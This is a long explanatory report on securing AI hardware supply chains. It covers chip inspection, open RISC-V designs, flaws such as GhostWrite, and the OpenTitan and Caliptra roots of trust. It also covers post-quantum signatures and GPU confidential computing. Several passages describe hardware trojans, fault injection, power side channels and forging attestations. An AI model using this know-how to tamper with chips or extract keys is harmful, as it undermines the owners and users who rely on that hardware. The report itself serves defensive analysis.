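If inspectors examine a tenth of the chips, 80 per cent of inspectors are honest and an honest inspector spots 90 per cent of alterations, then q is 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.072. A manufacturer that would lose $1 billion if caught would then have no financial reason to alter a chip for a gain of less than about $78 million. A state that wants a rival's secrets might value them at far more, or might force the manufacturer to take the risk.

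The system also needs a way to detect small trojans that leaves the chip working, and no such method exists yet. Destructive inspection is a poor fit because nobody can repeat it on the same chip. An inspector could show pictures of a trojan but would struggle to prove which chip they came from, so a dishonest inspector could frame an honest manufacturer.

Protection against physical attack can also make a chip harder to inspect. A remote user needs the chip to be protected before it reaches an operator they do not trust, but the protective layer may block infrared light. If the inspector adds the layer after looking at the chip, a second inspector can check the layer but not the circuit underneath. Flashbots suggests leaving some chips unprotected for a second inspection, or destroying a random few, but has not fully worked out either idea. It also leaves open who would choose the inspectors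 and who would settle disagreements between them.

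## What does an open instruction set make open, and what stays closed?

Publishing an instruction set architecture (ISA) does not reveal the circuits that carry out its instructions. The best-known open ISA is RISC-V, which began at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2010. Anyone may build a RISC-V processor without paying for a licence, whereas Arm charges for its ISA, and Intel and AMD control x86, which most servers use.

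According to Andrew Huang's blog, bunnie studios, companies are free to develop proprietary RISC-V processors, so they can keep the designs as secret as those of any Intel processor. Most commercial RISC-V processors are closed. Thomas, García Arribas and colleagues (2025), in *RISCover*, tested eight processor models on sale to the public and could find source code for only two.

### Seven things a chipmaker can publish

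| Layer | What an outsider can check if it is open | Open example |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction set | Whether the chip obeys each documented command | RISC-V |
| Core RTL | How the processor carries out commands, including any flaw or trojan in the source | Vexriscv, a small RISC-V core |
| Surrounding blocks | How data reach the core, and which other circuits can read or change them | The bus in OpenTitan, an open security chip |
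| EDA tools | Whether the software translates RTL faithfully | Yosys, a synthesis tool |
| PDK | What each standard cell contains and which rules the layout must follow | SkyWater's 130-nanometre kit |
| Layout | Where every transistor and wire should be | Chips made with open PDKs |
| Firmware | What runs before the operating system | The Baochip-1x's start-up program |

A company can open any of these layers and keep the others secret. If the RTL is open but the layout is closed, an outsider can find a badly designed circuit but cannot tell exactly where its transistors should be on the silicon. Open firmware is the easiest layer to verify, because users can compile the source and compare the result with the installed copy bit for bit.

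### Five open cores on another company's chip

Huang's Baochip-1x, the 22-nanometre chip whose memory blocks can be counted in infrared images, shows how far a small company can get today. Crossbar, a memory company, was designing a security chip and asked Huang for advice on open source. Huang writes in *Baochip-1x*, on bunnie studios, that he agreed on condition that he could put his own processor in unused space on the chip and sell that version under his own brand. This saved him the cost of a set of masks. According to an earlier post there, the extra core needed no royalty and took up so little silicon that its cost was "basically a rounding error".

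The chip has five open RISC-V cores. A Vexriscv core runs the main programs at 350 MHz, and four smaller PicoRV32 cores handle input and output at 700 MHz. The closed parts include the bus that connects the blocks, the circuit that drives the USB port, the clock generator, the voltage regulators and the input and output pads. Huang argues that these parts are effectively wires, because data should come out of them unchanged. He accepts that nobody can rule out a backdoor in a closed part, but says testers can check from outside how the part behaves.

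The comparison with wires suits the USB circuit and the pads better than the bus. Unlike a wire, which has a fixed destination, a bus uses the address on each request to select the block that receives it. A malicious bus could deliver every byte correctly and still send a copy of a secret key elsewhere. The bus follows a standard called AXI. *Xray*, a tool for testing AXI designs, treats the bus as a block that must keep different users' data apart, and has found 41 distinct flaws in such designs, though not in the Baochip-1x.

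*Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)* describes a practical example on a much larger processor. Researchers broke the isolation of AMD's protected virtual machines by manipulating Infinity Fabric, the proprietary network that links the parts of an AMD processor. They attacked a genuine product with no trojan in it, so the result provides little evidence about how likely a malicious bus is. But it shows that a circuit can undermine a chip's security without computing on the data.

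Some closed parts could corrupt a program even though they carry no data. A brief drop in voltage, or a clock pulse that arrives too early, can make a processor skip an instruction. Someone could build a voltage regulator or clock generator with a hidden trigger that causes such a fault.

External tests would probably miss such a trigger, for the same reason that factory tests miss other trojans. A trojan in the bus could also send secrets only when the bus was idle, leaving every legitimate transfer looking normal. Baochip's *Chip Source Code* explains that the usual simulation does not run the chip's real top-level design, because the bus, the analogue parts and some details of the self-tests are closed. Developers instead simulate a similar chip built around the same cores, which lets them examine the cores closely but not the real connections between them.

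The wires argument also leaves out a closed processor on the same die. Crossbar's version of the chip runs on an Arm core. Baochip, Huang's company, disables that core by setting fuses while testing the wafers. Baochip calls the disabled circuits "dead silicon" and says this is standard industry practice. Users have to trust that the fuses shut the Arm core off completely.

Huang's argument therefore holds in a weaker form. Publishing the cores leaves fewer places to hide a trojan, and those that remain are less convenient for an attacker than the processor. The bus is the most worrying of these places, but it can be published too. OpenTitan's *Bus Specification* describes a bus based on the public TileLink protocol, and the project also publishes the circuit.

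### A reader questions the encryption circuit

In the comments under Huang's post, a reader named Zach questioned Crossbar's circuit for the AES cipher. The circuit uses masking, a defence against attackers who measure a chip's power use. Masking splits each secret bit x into two shares, a and b, so that

x = a ⊕ b

where ⊕ gives 1 if exactly one of its inputs is 1. The chip chooses one share at random, so neither share reveals x by itself. To multiply x by another secret bit y, with shares c and d, the circuit has to bring the shares of different bits together:

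x·y = ac ⊕ ad ⊕ bc ⊕ bd

Once the intermediate results have settled, extra random bits keep them from revealing a secret. But signals arrive at slightly different times, so a gate's output can flicker before it settles. This flickering uses power and can depend on both shares of a secret, so an attacker who records the power used during many encryptions may be able to work out the key. Zach cited 2005 research that had already broken this type of masking.

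Zach recommended domain-oriented masking, which mixes the risky terms with fresh random bits and stores them briefly before combining them, so the flickering cannot spread. An AES circuit with this protection takes about five clock cycles per round of encryption, compared with about one without masking, according to Open Se Cura, a Google project for secure low-power AI chips.

Huang replied that he had neither designed nor reviewed the circuit. His own software uses AES instructions in the Vexriscv core and hides the real operations among dummy ones. Zach doubted that this would stop a determined attacker, who might be able to filter out the dummies.

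Crossbar's chief executive responded in April 2026 to published criticism of the same circuit. Davis (2026), in *Response to Recent Commentary on the CrossBar SPU*, says no current application uses the circuit. Crossbar had included it to run encrypted programs from external memory and later dropped that feature. Software can also make the chip skip clock cycles at random, which makes power measurements harder to line up.

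Davis adds that the attack in the cited research was on a 250-nanometre chip, whose gates use far more energy. The energy to switch a gate is roughly its capacitance times the square of the voltage:

- 250 nm: 15 fF × (2.5 V)² ≈ 94 fJ
- 22 nm: 0.5 fF × (0.8 V)² ≈ 0.32 fJ

The signal is therefore about 300 times weaker. Averaging n measurements reduces random noise by a factor of √n, so with the same noise an attacker would need about 300², or 90,000, times as many measurements. Better equipment than researchers had in 2005 would lower that number. Davis accepts that the attack might be feasible despite this difference and agrees that domain-oriented masking would be better.

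Nobody has publicly demonstrated an attack on this circuit, and customers who don't use it are not at risk from it. The exchange is still a fair example of the benefits of open RTL, because an outsider found a weakness by reading the code and customers now know which circuit to avoid. But the foundry had already made wafers when Zach commented, so the warning came too late to change those chips.

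### GhostWrite, a flaw outside the published code

GhostWrite, a flaw in the C910 and C920 processors from Alibaba's subsidiary T-Head, is much more serious. It lets any program write to any part of the computer's memory. Operating systems normally prevent this by giving each program its own set of virtual addresses, which the processor translates into physical locations. A few faulty instructions skip this translation and write one byte directly to a physical address the program specifies.

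Thomas and colleagues found the GhostWrite flaw by running the same short sequences of instructions on different RISC-V processors and investigating when one behaved differently from the others. The method does not need source code, and it found the flaw in less than a second.

The team showed that an ordinary user could take full control of the machine. The attack worked every time on three C910 boards, and also on a rented cloud server. A longer version that reads other programs' memory took 32 to 94 seconds and succeeded in all 20 attempts. The only remedy is to turn off the vector unit, which processes many numbers at once. Doing so slowed memory copying on the C910 by up to 33 per cent. Intel and AMD can sometimes repair such flaws by updating a processor's microcode, but these simpler processors have no microcode to update.

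GhostWrite is a flaw in T-Head's processor design, not in the RISC-V specification, and other RISC-V processors do not have it. The open ISA helped the team find it, because processors from different companies that follow a common specification should give the same answers. But the freedom to extend RISC-V probably contributed to the flaw. T-Head built its vector unit to an early draft of the vector extension, and Thomas and colleagues suspect that companies' additions are prone to flaws because standard tests concentrate on the official instructions. Michely (2024), in *GhostWrite vulnerability breaks integrity of T-Head RISC-V CPU*, adds that there is no central registry for companies' own extensions, so two processors may use the same code for different instructions.

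The C910 was also supposed to be an open core. But T-Head published its RTL without the vector unit, so outsiders could not read the code for the faulty circuit. When Thomas and colleagues ran the GhostWrite instruction in a simulation of the published design, the instruction failed. They concluded that the published source of an open core may not be the code used to make the chip.

They found a different flaw in T-Head's smaller C906, where a short sequence of instructions, including one that T-Head added to RISC-V, freezes the processor until someone restarts it. The flaw was in the RTL that T-Head had published in 2021, but apparently nobody noticed it until the team found it on a real chip and reported it in February 2024. Cascade, a leading program for testing RTL, ran on the C906 and C910 code for 14 days and missed the flaw because it didn't test the T-Head instructions involved.

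### Do more readers make a chip safer?

Supporters of open hardware argue that independent reviewers find mistakes the designers missed. Some reviewers also attack the physical chip. *Laser Fault Injection on the TROPIC01 Open-Source Secure Element*, from the Donjon team at the hardware-wallet company Ledger, describes using a laser to make a security chip accept unauthorised firmware. The chip's maker, Tropic Square, publishes its RTL and firmware. The chip's protected storage for secrets withstood the attack. Users of a closed chip seldom get such a detailed public account of what failed and what did not.

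Openness also means that no single company decides which protections a chip may have. A memory management unit translates virtual addresses and keeps programs apart. Arm leaves it out of its cheapest family of cores. Huang thinks Arm does this to protect sales of its more expensive cores, since a chip without the unit cannot run Linux normally. With RISC-V, he could add one. A customer who dislikes Baochip's decisions can also use the published code to design a different chip, though having it manufactured would take a lot of money.

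For supply-chain risk, openness seems to help defenders more than attackers, even though attackers can read the code too. Flashbots, which favours open hardware, accepts that secrecy slows attacks. A public design saves an outsider a great deal of work in planning a power or laser attack. But secrecy is much less effective against the foundry, whose staff can work from the layout, and it stops users from checking the design.

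A stronger objection is that few people read the code. Davis, whose company, Crossbar, sells an open chip, admits that community review works only if a community examines the design, and that Crossbar has some way to go to build one. Published code can also be nearly unreadable. Chips and Cheese's *Alibaba/T-HEAD's Xuantie C910* says that some of the C910's code was probably generated automatically from a source T-Head has not released, and describes reading it as slow and painful.

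Automated testing can partly make up for the shortage of people reading the code. *SimFuzz* (2026) describes a program that feeds altered instruction sequences to simulated RISC-V processors, and reports critical security bugs in mainstream designs. Anyone can run such a program on open RTL before a chip is made, when mistakes are still cheap to fix. But simulation is slow. Cascade ran only 26 instructions a second on the C910's code, while Thomas and colleagues tested up to 59,205 a second on a real T-Head processor. Open RTL and tests on finished chips therefore complement each other, and only tests on finished chips can reveal that a company is selling a different design from the one it published.

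### Why open layouts mean old factories

A designer needs an open PDK to publish a layout, and foundries offer them only for old processes. SkyWater's 130-nanometre kit, which Google helped release in 2020, was the first to attract wide use. GlobalFoundries followed with a 180-nanometre kit, and the German research institute IHP offers one at 130 nanometres. A 55-nanometre kit for the Chinese foundry ICsprout appeared in 2025. Leading accelerators use processes of 5 nanometres or below.

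Flashbots estimates that making the same chip at 130 nanometres instead of 28 can cost 20 times as much and make its speed or power use 5 to 10 times worse. It does not show how it reached these figures, but simple geometry gives a similar result for cost. If every feature grows in proportion, the chip's area grows by

(130 ÷ 28)² ≈ 21.6

so each wafer yields about a twentieth as many chips. Older wafers are cheaper, which should reduce the difference, and so are older masks, so a small production run may even cost less at 130 nanometres. For a large chip the penalty is prohibitive. By the same rule, a 22-nanometre chip 4 millimetres on a side would measure about 24 millimetres on a side at 130 nanometres, which is close to the size of a large GPU. The open kits also have poor support for fast on-chip memory, according to Flashbots, and AI accelerators need a lot of it.

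The design software is less of an obstacle. Yosys turns RTL into a netlist, OpenROAD places the gates and routes the wires, and Verilator simulates the design. All three are open source, so designers can protect them with Wheeler's defence against Thompson's compiler attack.

Manufacturing is harder to arrange. Efabless, a company that organised shared production runs for open designs, closed in February 2025. FOSSi Foundation's *First Speakers Confirmed for Latch-Up 2026* (2026) reports that five designs have since gone through a SkyWater run organised by the EDA company Cadence. In the same newsletter, Efabless co-founder Mohamed Kassem says that "the tools are no longer the barrier" and that open silicon now has to move from research into products.

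Huang expects that fully open chips will need more than a decade to compete on price. He therefore prefers to sell a partly open chip now, the Baochip-1x, so that programmers write software that will also run on more open chips later. Because the Baochip-1x is only partly open, though, outsiders cannot compare the chip with its layout.

### What is open in AI hardware?

Nvidia's GPUs contain many RISC-V processors, but users cannot inspect any of them. The company said in 2024 that each of its chips has 10 to 40 RISC-V cores, which handle tasks such as start-up, security and power management. Nvidia designed these cores itself and has not published their RTL. Its open-source Linux driver loads a closed firmware file onto one of them. The open ISA saves Nvidia licence fees and gives it control over these cores, but customers learn nothing from it about how the GPU works.

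Tenstorrent, a chip company founded in Canada, is more open. Small RISC-V cores in its accelerators move data and send commands to the arithmetic units, and the company publishes the compilers and low-level software that control them. Programmers can see the commands their software gives the chip in much more detail than on most accelerators, but they cannot read the RTL of the arithmetic units or the memory controllers. Tenstorrent's Blackhole card reads its memory at 512 gigabytes a second, compared with 3,350 for Nvidia's H100, and memory speed often limits how fast a large language model produces text.

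Designers have published complete RTL only for much smaller accelerators. In 2017, Nvidia released NVDLA, a design for running image-recognition models in cars and other devices. Google keeps the RTL of its large TPU chips secret but has published a RISC-V design for battery-powered devices, the Coral NPU, which grew out of Open Se Cura. Researchers at Georgia Tech built Vortex, an open GPU based on RISC-V, and ran it on a programmable chip.

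| Open design | Peak operations per second | H100 at the same precision | H100's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVDLA, largest published version at 1 GHz | 4.1 trillion (8-bit) | 1,979 trillion | about 480 times |
| Coral NPU | 0.5 trillion (8-bit) | 1,979 trillion | about 3,900 times |
| Vortex, 32 cores on a programmable chip | 0.026 trillion (32-bit) | 67 trillion | about 2,600 times |

The comparison is unfair to the small designs in some ways. The Coral NPU uses only a few milliwatts, while an H100 can use 700 watts, and Vortex would run faster as a custom chip. But the H100 dates from 2022 and is no longer Nvidia's fastest accelerator, so the gap to the leading products is even wider. Joining hundreds of NVDLA units would not eliminate the gap, because they would need fast memory and links between chips, and the best designs for those are closed.

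The most ambitious open processor cores are not AI accelerators. *Two Open RISC-V Projects Chart Divergent Paths to High Performance* (McLeod, 2026) describes XiangShan, a fast general-purpose core from China, and Ara, a vector processor from ETH Zürich. Ara's vector instructions suit the arithmetic of AI models, but Ara is a research design and lacks the memory system of a large accelerator. XiangShan's developers want its third generation to match the performance of Arm's Neoverse N2, a server core from 2021. Such a chip could replace the general-purpose processor in an AI server, but closed accelerators would still do nearly all of a model's arithmetic.

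## How does an open root of trust work?

Chip companies have been more willing to open the root of trust than most other parts of an AI server. The root of trust is small, and publishing it reveals little about what makes the rest of the chip fast. The two main open designs are OpenTitan, which is mainly a separate security chip, and Caliptra, a circuit block that chipmakers build into processors, accelerators and storage drives. CHIPS Alliance (2025), the industry group that maintains Caliptra, puts the block's size at about a quarter of a square millimetre, or roughly 1/3,000 of an H100's die.

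Both projects aim to let an owner or remote user find out which firmware a machine has started. Google's *Fabrication begins for production OpenTitan silicon* (2025) says "You can't just ask the code itself". Malicious firmware could give the same answer as legitimate firmware, so the check begins with code that nobody can change, and each stage checks the next before running it.

### A measured start-up, step by step

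In Caliptra, the sequence is roughly as follows:

1. When the power comes on, a small processor runs start-up code from read-only memory (ROM). This code is part of the silicon, so no update can change it.
2. The ROM code receives the first piece of updatable firmware and calculates its hash, a 384-bit fingerprint that changes completely if a single bit of the firmware changes. Engineers call this hash a measurement.
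3. The ROM code checks two digital signatures on the firmware, one from the chipmaker and one from the machine's owner. Fuses on the chip hold a hash of the chipmaker's public keys, so an attacker cannot substitute another set. A counter in the fuses lets the ROM code reject old versions with known flaws.
4. If the firmware passes, the ROM code derives a secret and a pair of signing keys for it, and signs a certificate that contains the firmware's hash. The firmware then starts and does the same for the next piece.
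5. A remote verifier sends a nonce, a random number it has not used before. The machine signs the nonce with the last key in the chain and returns it with all the certificates. Nobody can pass off an old report as new, because it would contain the wrong nonce.
6. The verifier follows the certificates back to the chipmaker and compares the hashes with a list of approved versions. If they match, it can send the machine secrets such as the key to a model.

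The signature check blocks firmware that the chipmaker and owner have not approved. The measurement records whatever ran, so a verifier can also refuse an approved version that later turns out to be flawed. The measurement could also help when the signature check misses bad firmware. With the Supermicro flaws, the controller checked one piece of code and installed another. A separate root of trust that hashed the installed code would have recorded the difference.

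### Why altered firmware gets a different key

Caliptra derives its keys according to DICE, a standard from the Trusted Computing Group. The first secret, S₀, comes from random data unique to the chip. Each stage then calculates the next stage's secret from its own secret and the hash of the next code:

S_(n+1) = HMAC(S_n, H(C_(n+1)))

Here C_(n+1) is the next stage's code and H is the hash function. HMAC mixes a secret with other data so that nobody can predict the result without the secret. Caliptra's first firmware step also mixes in security settings, such as whether the chip's debugging port is open. Each stage's signing keys come from its secret.

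Suppose an attacker replaces the first firmware, C₁, with an altered version, C₁′, that somehow passes the signature check. The ROM code then calculates

S₁′ = HMAC(S₀, H(C₁′))

which differs from S₁, so the altered firmware gets a different signing key. It cannot work out the original key, because that requires S₀, which the chip keeps out of its reach. The attacker could try to find altered firmware with the same hash as the original, but this would take about 2^384 attempts. All later secrets depend on S₁, so they change as well.

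The altered first-stage firmware can still use its new key to sign false statements about the second stage. But the ROM code has already signed a certificate that links this key to the hash of C₁′, which is not on the verifier's list. Verifiers read the certificates in order so that they detect the altered firmware before relying on anything it signed.

Data centres often update firmware without restarting the machine, which creates another gap. A flawed version B might run for an hour between two good versions, A and C, and leave something harmful behind. Caliptra therefore keeps a running record R and updates it with each new measurement m:

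R_new = H(R_old ‖ m)

where ‖ means joining two pieces of data. Version B can add to the record but cannot reset it, so A→B→C gives a different result from A→C. The machine also supplies a log of its updates, and the verifier repeats the calculation to check that the log is complete.

A measurement describes the code as it was when loaded. It would not reveal an attack on the wires between a processor and its memory, or a later change to data in memory, such as Eclypsium's change to a model's weights. A hardware trojan would not alter any of the hashes either. If the firmware is closed, a correct hash shows only that the machine runs the version the chipmaker approved.

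### OpenTitan, a separate security chip

Google launched OpenTitan in 2019, building on its Titan security chips, and the non-profit company lowRISC maintains the project. The first version, Earl Grey, has a 32-bit Ibex processor core, several encryption circuits and a coprocessor for the very large numbers used in signatures. Ibex is the open core that Dorschel and colleagues subverted by swapping two or three cells in its layout.

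A root of trust must also resist fault injection, in which an attacker disturbs the chip with a laser, an electromagnetic pulse or a dip in voltage to make the processor skip a step, such as a signature check. The usual defence is to do each calculation twice. OpenTitan does this with a second copy of its Ibex core, and the chip raises an alarm if the results differ.

OpenTitan publishes its RTL, firmware, documentation and tests. Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) reports that more than 40,000 tests run every night and cover over 90 per cent of the design. But the layout and some of the circuits are closed. Co-founder Dominic Rizzo said in Electronic Design's *Open for Business* (2024) that the team had filled the last gaps with proprietary blocks because building its own would not have been worth the effort.

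In March 2026 Google announced that Chromebooks with OpenTitan chips made by Nuvoton were on sale. It expected to deploy the chip in its data centres later that year. Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* now lists OpenTitan among the open projects used in Titan chips, but the list does not identify any servers.

A version of OpenTitan called Darjeeling fits inside a larger chip. The Stack reports that Rivos, a company designing RISC-V chips for AI, adapted OpenTitan to sit on its own die. According to OpenTitan's timeline, Rivos announced a tape-out of Darjeeling in October 2025. A tape-out is some way from a product customers can buy.

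### Caliptra, a block inside the processor

AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia founded Caliptra in 2022. Anyone can contribute, but CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025) explains that the four founders decide major technical questions by a three-quarters vote.

The designers put the root-of-trust block inside the main chip because a separate security chip has exposed wires, which are far easier to tamper with than connections inside a die. CHIPS Alliance notes that a reasonably skilled attacker can add a device to those wires and bypass the security chip's checks. Trammell Hudson's prototype on a Supermicro board altered firmware in much the same way.

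Caliptra contains a RISC-V core, encryption circuits and a key vault that lets those circuits use a secret without revealing it to software. *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025) reports Microsoft's count of 1,640,145 logic gates in the complete version, about 62 per cent of them for encryption and key storage.

A chipmaker can use Caliptra in two ways. In the simpler one, Caliptra measures firmware and signs reports, while other circuits manage the start-up. In the fuller one, added in version 2.0, Caliptra also controls which firmware the rest of the chip may run. A part such as the server's management controller sends the firmware, and Caliptra checks it before it runs. An attacker who controls the management controller can send altered firmware, but Caliptra should reject it.

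CHIPS Alliance assumes that an attacker in the supply chain has "essentially unlimited time to glitch the chip" and try to extract its keys. The design therefore erases its secrets when someone opens the debugging port, and the specification recommends decoy values to confuse power measurements. The specification also requires enough shielding that no one can read the fuses without destroying the chip.

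The Caliptra project publishes its specification, RTL, firmware and test results, but each chipmaker must provide the fuses, the analogue parts, the physical layout and the set-up at the factory. Two chips with identical Caliptra code could therefore differ greatly in how well they resist physical attack, and a customer could not see the difference.

| | OpenTitan | Caliptra |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Separate chip; a version for larger chips has taped out | Block inside a larger chip |
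| Latest version | First generation on sale, second in development | 2.1 published, 2.2 in development |
| Known use in late 2026 | Chromebooks; Google's Titan chips | Google's servers; no AI accelerator named |
| Still closed | Layout and some bought-in circuits | Layout, fuses, analogue parts and factory set-up |

It is harder to establish which products contain Caliptra. The specification lists it as a commitment for Google's and Microsoft's own cloud chips and for AMD's server products, but this is a plan and doesn't prove that any have shipped with it. Nvidia is not on that list, although it is a Caliptra founder and the best-known maker of AI accelerators. Google Cloud lists Caliptra as part of its server security, and Axiado says it has built Caliptra into its chip for controlling servers.

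AMD's newest server processor, Venice, is a likely candidate to use Caliptra. ITdaily's *AMD Epyc Venice* reports that the processor's root of trust has post-quantum cryptography, which recent versions of Caliptra also provide. AMD says each of its Helios AI racks combines 18 of these processors with 72 accelerators. Neither source mentions Caliptra.

CHIPS Alliance (2025) announced the RTL for version 2.1 in October 2025. Going from RTL to tape-out usually takes one to two years, so few finished chips are likely to contain it yet.

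### Who could keep a copy of the key?

The whole chain depends on the chip's first secret. Anyone with a copy can calculate the keys for any approved firmware and imitate the chip from another machine. There are three main ways to give a chip this secret:

| Method | Source of the secret | Who could keep a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Key injection | A machine outside the chip | Whoever runs that machine or can read its connection to the chip |
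| On-chip random generator | Electrical noise in the chip | Anyone who reads the secret before the chip locks it away, or the fuses later |
| Physical unclonable function (PUF) | Tiny differences between chips | Anyone who reads the output during set-up, or a maker who builds a fake PUF |

With key injection, the user has to trust that the company deleted its copy of the secret. If the chip generates the secret itself, as Apple's Secure Enclave security processor does, nobody needs to see it. But the chip still has to store the secret, usually in fuses, and Bellemare warns that attackers can read fuses with imaging equipment. Flashbots suggests generating the secret only when an inspector or the operator receives the chip, so that nobody who handled the chip earlier could have copied it.

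A PUF does not need to store the secret. No factory can make two circuits exactly alike, so a PUF measures small differences, for example in how fast signals travel, and turns them into a number. The chip produces the number again each time it starts. Heat and voltage disturb the measurement, so the chip also needs error correction. If each bit came out wrong 5 per cent of the time, a 256-bit key would be completely right with a probability of only

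0.95^256 ≈ 0.000002

or about once in 500,000 attempts.

In principle, not even the manufacturer can predict or copy a PUF, and probing it should change its output and destroy the key. Bellemare considers PUFs a very good candidate but wants more research into their limits. Attackers have used machine learning to imitate PUFs that produce many outputs from different inputs, although the simpler kind that produces a single key has resisted attack better. A dishonest manufacturer could also replace the PUF with a circuit that outputs a number the manufacturer already knows, but an inspector might find this hardware trojan. Flashbots favours combining a random generator with a PUF, because an attacker would then need two secrets.

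Caliptra 2.0 lets a chipmaker either inject the number or have Caliptra generate it at random, so a user cannot tell from the published RTL which method the chipmaker chose. Even if Caliptra generates the number, it must still send the number to the chipmaker's fuse circuits. Before using the number, Caliptra unscrambles it with a key built into the design. An insider who knows that key and reads the number on its way to the fuses could calculate the chip's secret. CHIPS Alliance expects any key in the RTL to lose its value within a few quarters, because an attacker can extract it by destroying a single chip.

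The owner can add protection after delivery. Caliptra has 32 bytes of fuses for random data that the owner chooses. In simplified form, the first secret then becomes

S₀ = HMAC(D, E)

where D is the factory's secret and E is the owner's data. Someone who copied D at the factory cannot calculate the new S₀. The owner has to register the new key while sure of talking to the real chip, because a thief with D could try to register a false one at that moment. The method does not protect a chip that goes back for repair with E already in its fuses, since someone could then copy both. It also helps a data centre's operator more than the customers who rent its machines, because they have to trust the operator's register.

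### Signature algorithms that nobody can update

A digital signature is secure only as long as a certain mathematical problem is hard to solve. Caliptra's older signature algorithm, ECDSA, uses elliptic curves, and a large enough quantum computer could forge its signatures. Post-quantum algorithms rely on problems that should be hard for quantum computers too.

Most software can switch algorithms with an update, but the ROM code in a root of trust cannot. The maker could add a new algorithm to the firmware, but the ROM code would still use the old one to decide whether to run that firmware. Anyone able to forge the old signature could replace the firmware, including the new algorithm. Older chips may also lack the memory for post-quantum keys and signatures, which are much longer:

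| Algorithm | Mathematical basis | Public key | Signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA P-384 | Elliptic curves | 96 bytes | 96 bytes |
| LMS | Hash functions | 48 bytes | 1,620 bytes |
| ML-DSA-87 | Lattices, grids of points in many dimensions | 2,592 bytes | 4,627 bytes |

Caliptra 2.x signs every certificate twice, with ECDSA and ML-DSA. Firmware also needs two signatures, one with ECDSA and the other with either ML-DSA or LMS. If the verifier checks both signatures, an attacker must forge both. OpenTitan's first generation can check firmware signed with SLH-DSA, a hash-based signature scheme. Google plans to add ML-DSA for start-up and attestation in the second generation.

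The choice became more urgent on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while separately testing unreleased AI models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies' joint statement names no algorithm, so outsiders cannot tell which chips, if any, are at risk. It describes no immediate threat to the public and excludes NIST's post-quantum standards from the affected cryptography.

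Both companies plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027. An accelerator whose ROM code can verify only older signatures cannot make this move. Anyone who broke its signature algorithm could sign malicious firmware that the chip would accept, or forge its attestation reports. Three days before the joint statement, the NSA warned in a press release that roots of trust "may be difficult or impossible to update after acquisition" and that some owners may have to replace hardware (Design & Reuse, *NSA Advises Immediate Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography to Protect National Security Systems*). *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that new equipment for American national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027.

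Attacks could also weaken the new algorithms. Otto reports that separate Anthropic research, published the same week, weakened the mathematics behind ML-DSA without breaking it in practice. The joint statement describes the two sets of findings as unrelated. Earlier in the year, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an AI-assisted attack that significantly weakened HAWK, another post-quantum signature scheme. No production system used HAWK.

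Combining signatures with different mathematical foundations, as Caliptra does, is therefore sensible. For firmware, LMS looks like the more cautious choice to pair with ECDSA, because it depends only on a hash function. But the signer must never reuse an LMS one-time key. That is manageable for a chipmaker that signs a few firmware versions a year but would be difficult for a chip that signs reports all day, so Caliptra's attestation uses ECDSA and ML-DSA. If both were broken, a chip that used LMS for firmware could still reject forged updates, but it could no longer prove its identity.

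### What have reviewers found?

The most thorough published review of OpenTitan is *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer AISEC. Researchers opened pre-production and production chips by etching and milling. They then attacked the processor core, memory and encryption circuits with lasers and electromagnetic pulses, and checked whether side channels leaked secrets.

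Fraunhofer AISEC's *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)* reports that the work led to several improvements. Neither account describes individual flaws, so readers cannot judge how serious they were. The institute worked closely with Google and lowRISC, which makes the review less independent than its title suggests. However, the test tools are public, so another laboratory could repeat the attacks.

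Bryankel describes reviews of Caliptra by outside security firms and mathematical checks of selected properties by others. CHIPS Alliance acknowledges a weakness in how version 1.0 registers a new chip. The chip sends the factory a certificate request, and someone who controls the connection could substitute their own and obtain a genuine certificate for a fake device. Version 2.0 protects these requests against changes.

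Researchers have also attacked Caliptra's post-quantum circuit. In 2025 Karabulut and Azarderakhsh reported recovering secret keys from its ML-DSA hardware with about 10,000 power measurements. An attacker with those keys could forge the chip's certificates. Bryankel says the circuit in version 2.1 has defences against side channels, but chips already made with an earlier circuit cannot receive them.

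lowRISC, Google, Microsoft and others plan wider tests for version 2.2, covering the processor core, the random-number generator and several encryption circuits (CHIPS Alliance, 2026). lowRISC's *OpenTitan ships in Chromebooks* notes that Caliptra already reuses parts of OpenTitan. Reviewing a shared part therefore benefits both projects, but a flaw that reviewers miss could also end up in both.

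## Can someone with physical access forge a server's attestation?

Someone with physical access can forge attestations on several generations of Intel servers. In autumn 2025, researchers extracted the signing key from an up-to-date machine with less than $1,000 of equipment, then used it to sign attestation reports for unprotected computers. The attack also affects AI accelerators, because the protected mode of an Nvidia GPU depends on the server's main processor.

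### What confidential computing promises

Confidential computing means running programs inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), so data stay secret even while a processor works on them. Schneier (2025) explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that this separates the company that runs the chip from the company that secures it and from the customer who controls the data. A hospital could send patient records to a model in the cloud without letting the cloud company read them. A model's owner could rent servers abroad and release the key to the weights only after checking each server's attestation.

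Most servers do this with a confidential virtual machine, a simulated computer whose memory the processor encrypts so that the host's operating system cannot read it. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Nvidia extended the protection to GPUs with the H100. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the combination protects the weights, prompts, answers and intermediate results, including on the links between chips.

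Nvidia publishes few details, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced the system together from patents, open driver code and experiments on an H100. In outline, it works like this:

1. The confidential virtual machine starts on the main processor and loads Nvidia's driver.
2. The driver and the GPU agree on a shared secret, from which they derive separate keys for each channel between them.
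3. The GPU blocks the host from its protected memory and most of its control registers. When the team scanned about 4.2 million register positions, only 1,042 still returned a nonzero value.
4. The GPU signs an attestation report with 64 measurement records, and software in the virtual machine checks it.
5. The virtual machine encrypts its data and puts them in a shared buffer. The GPU copies them into its own memory and decrypts them there.

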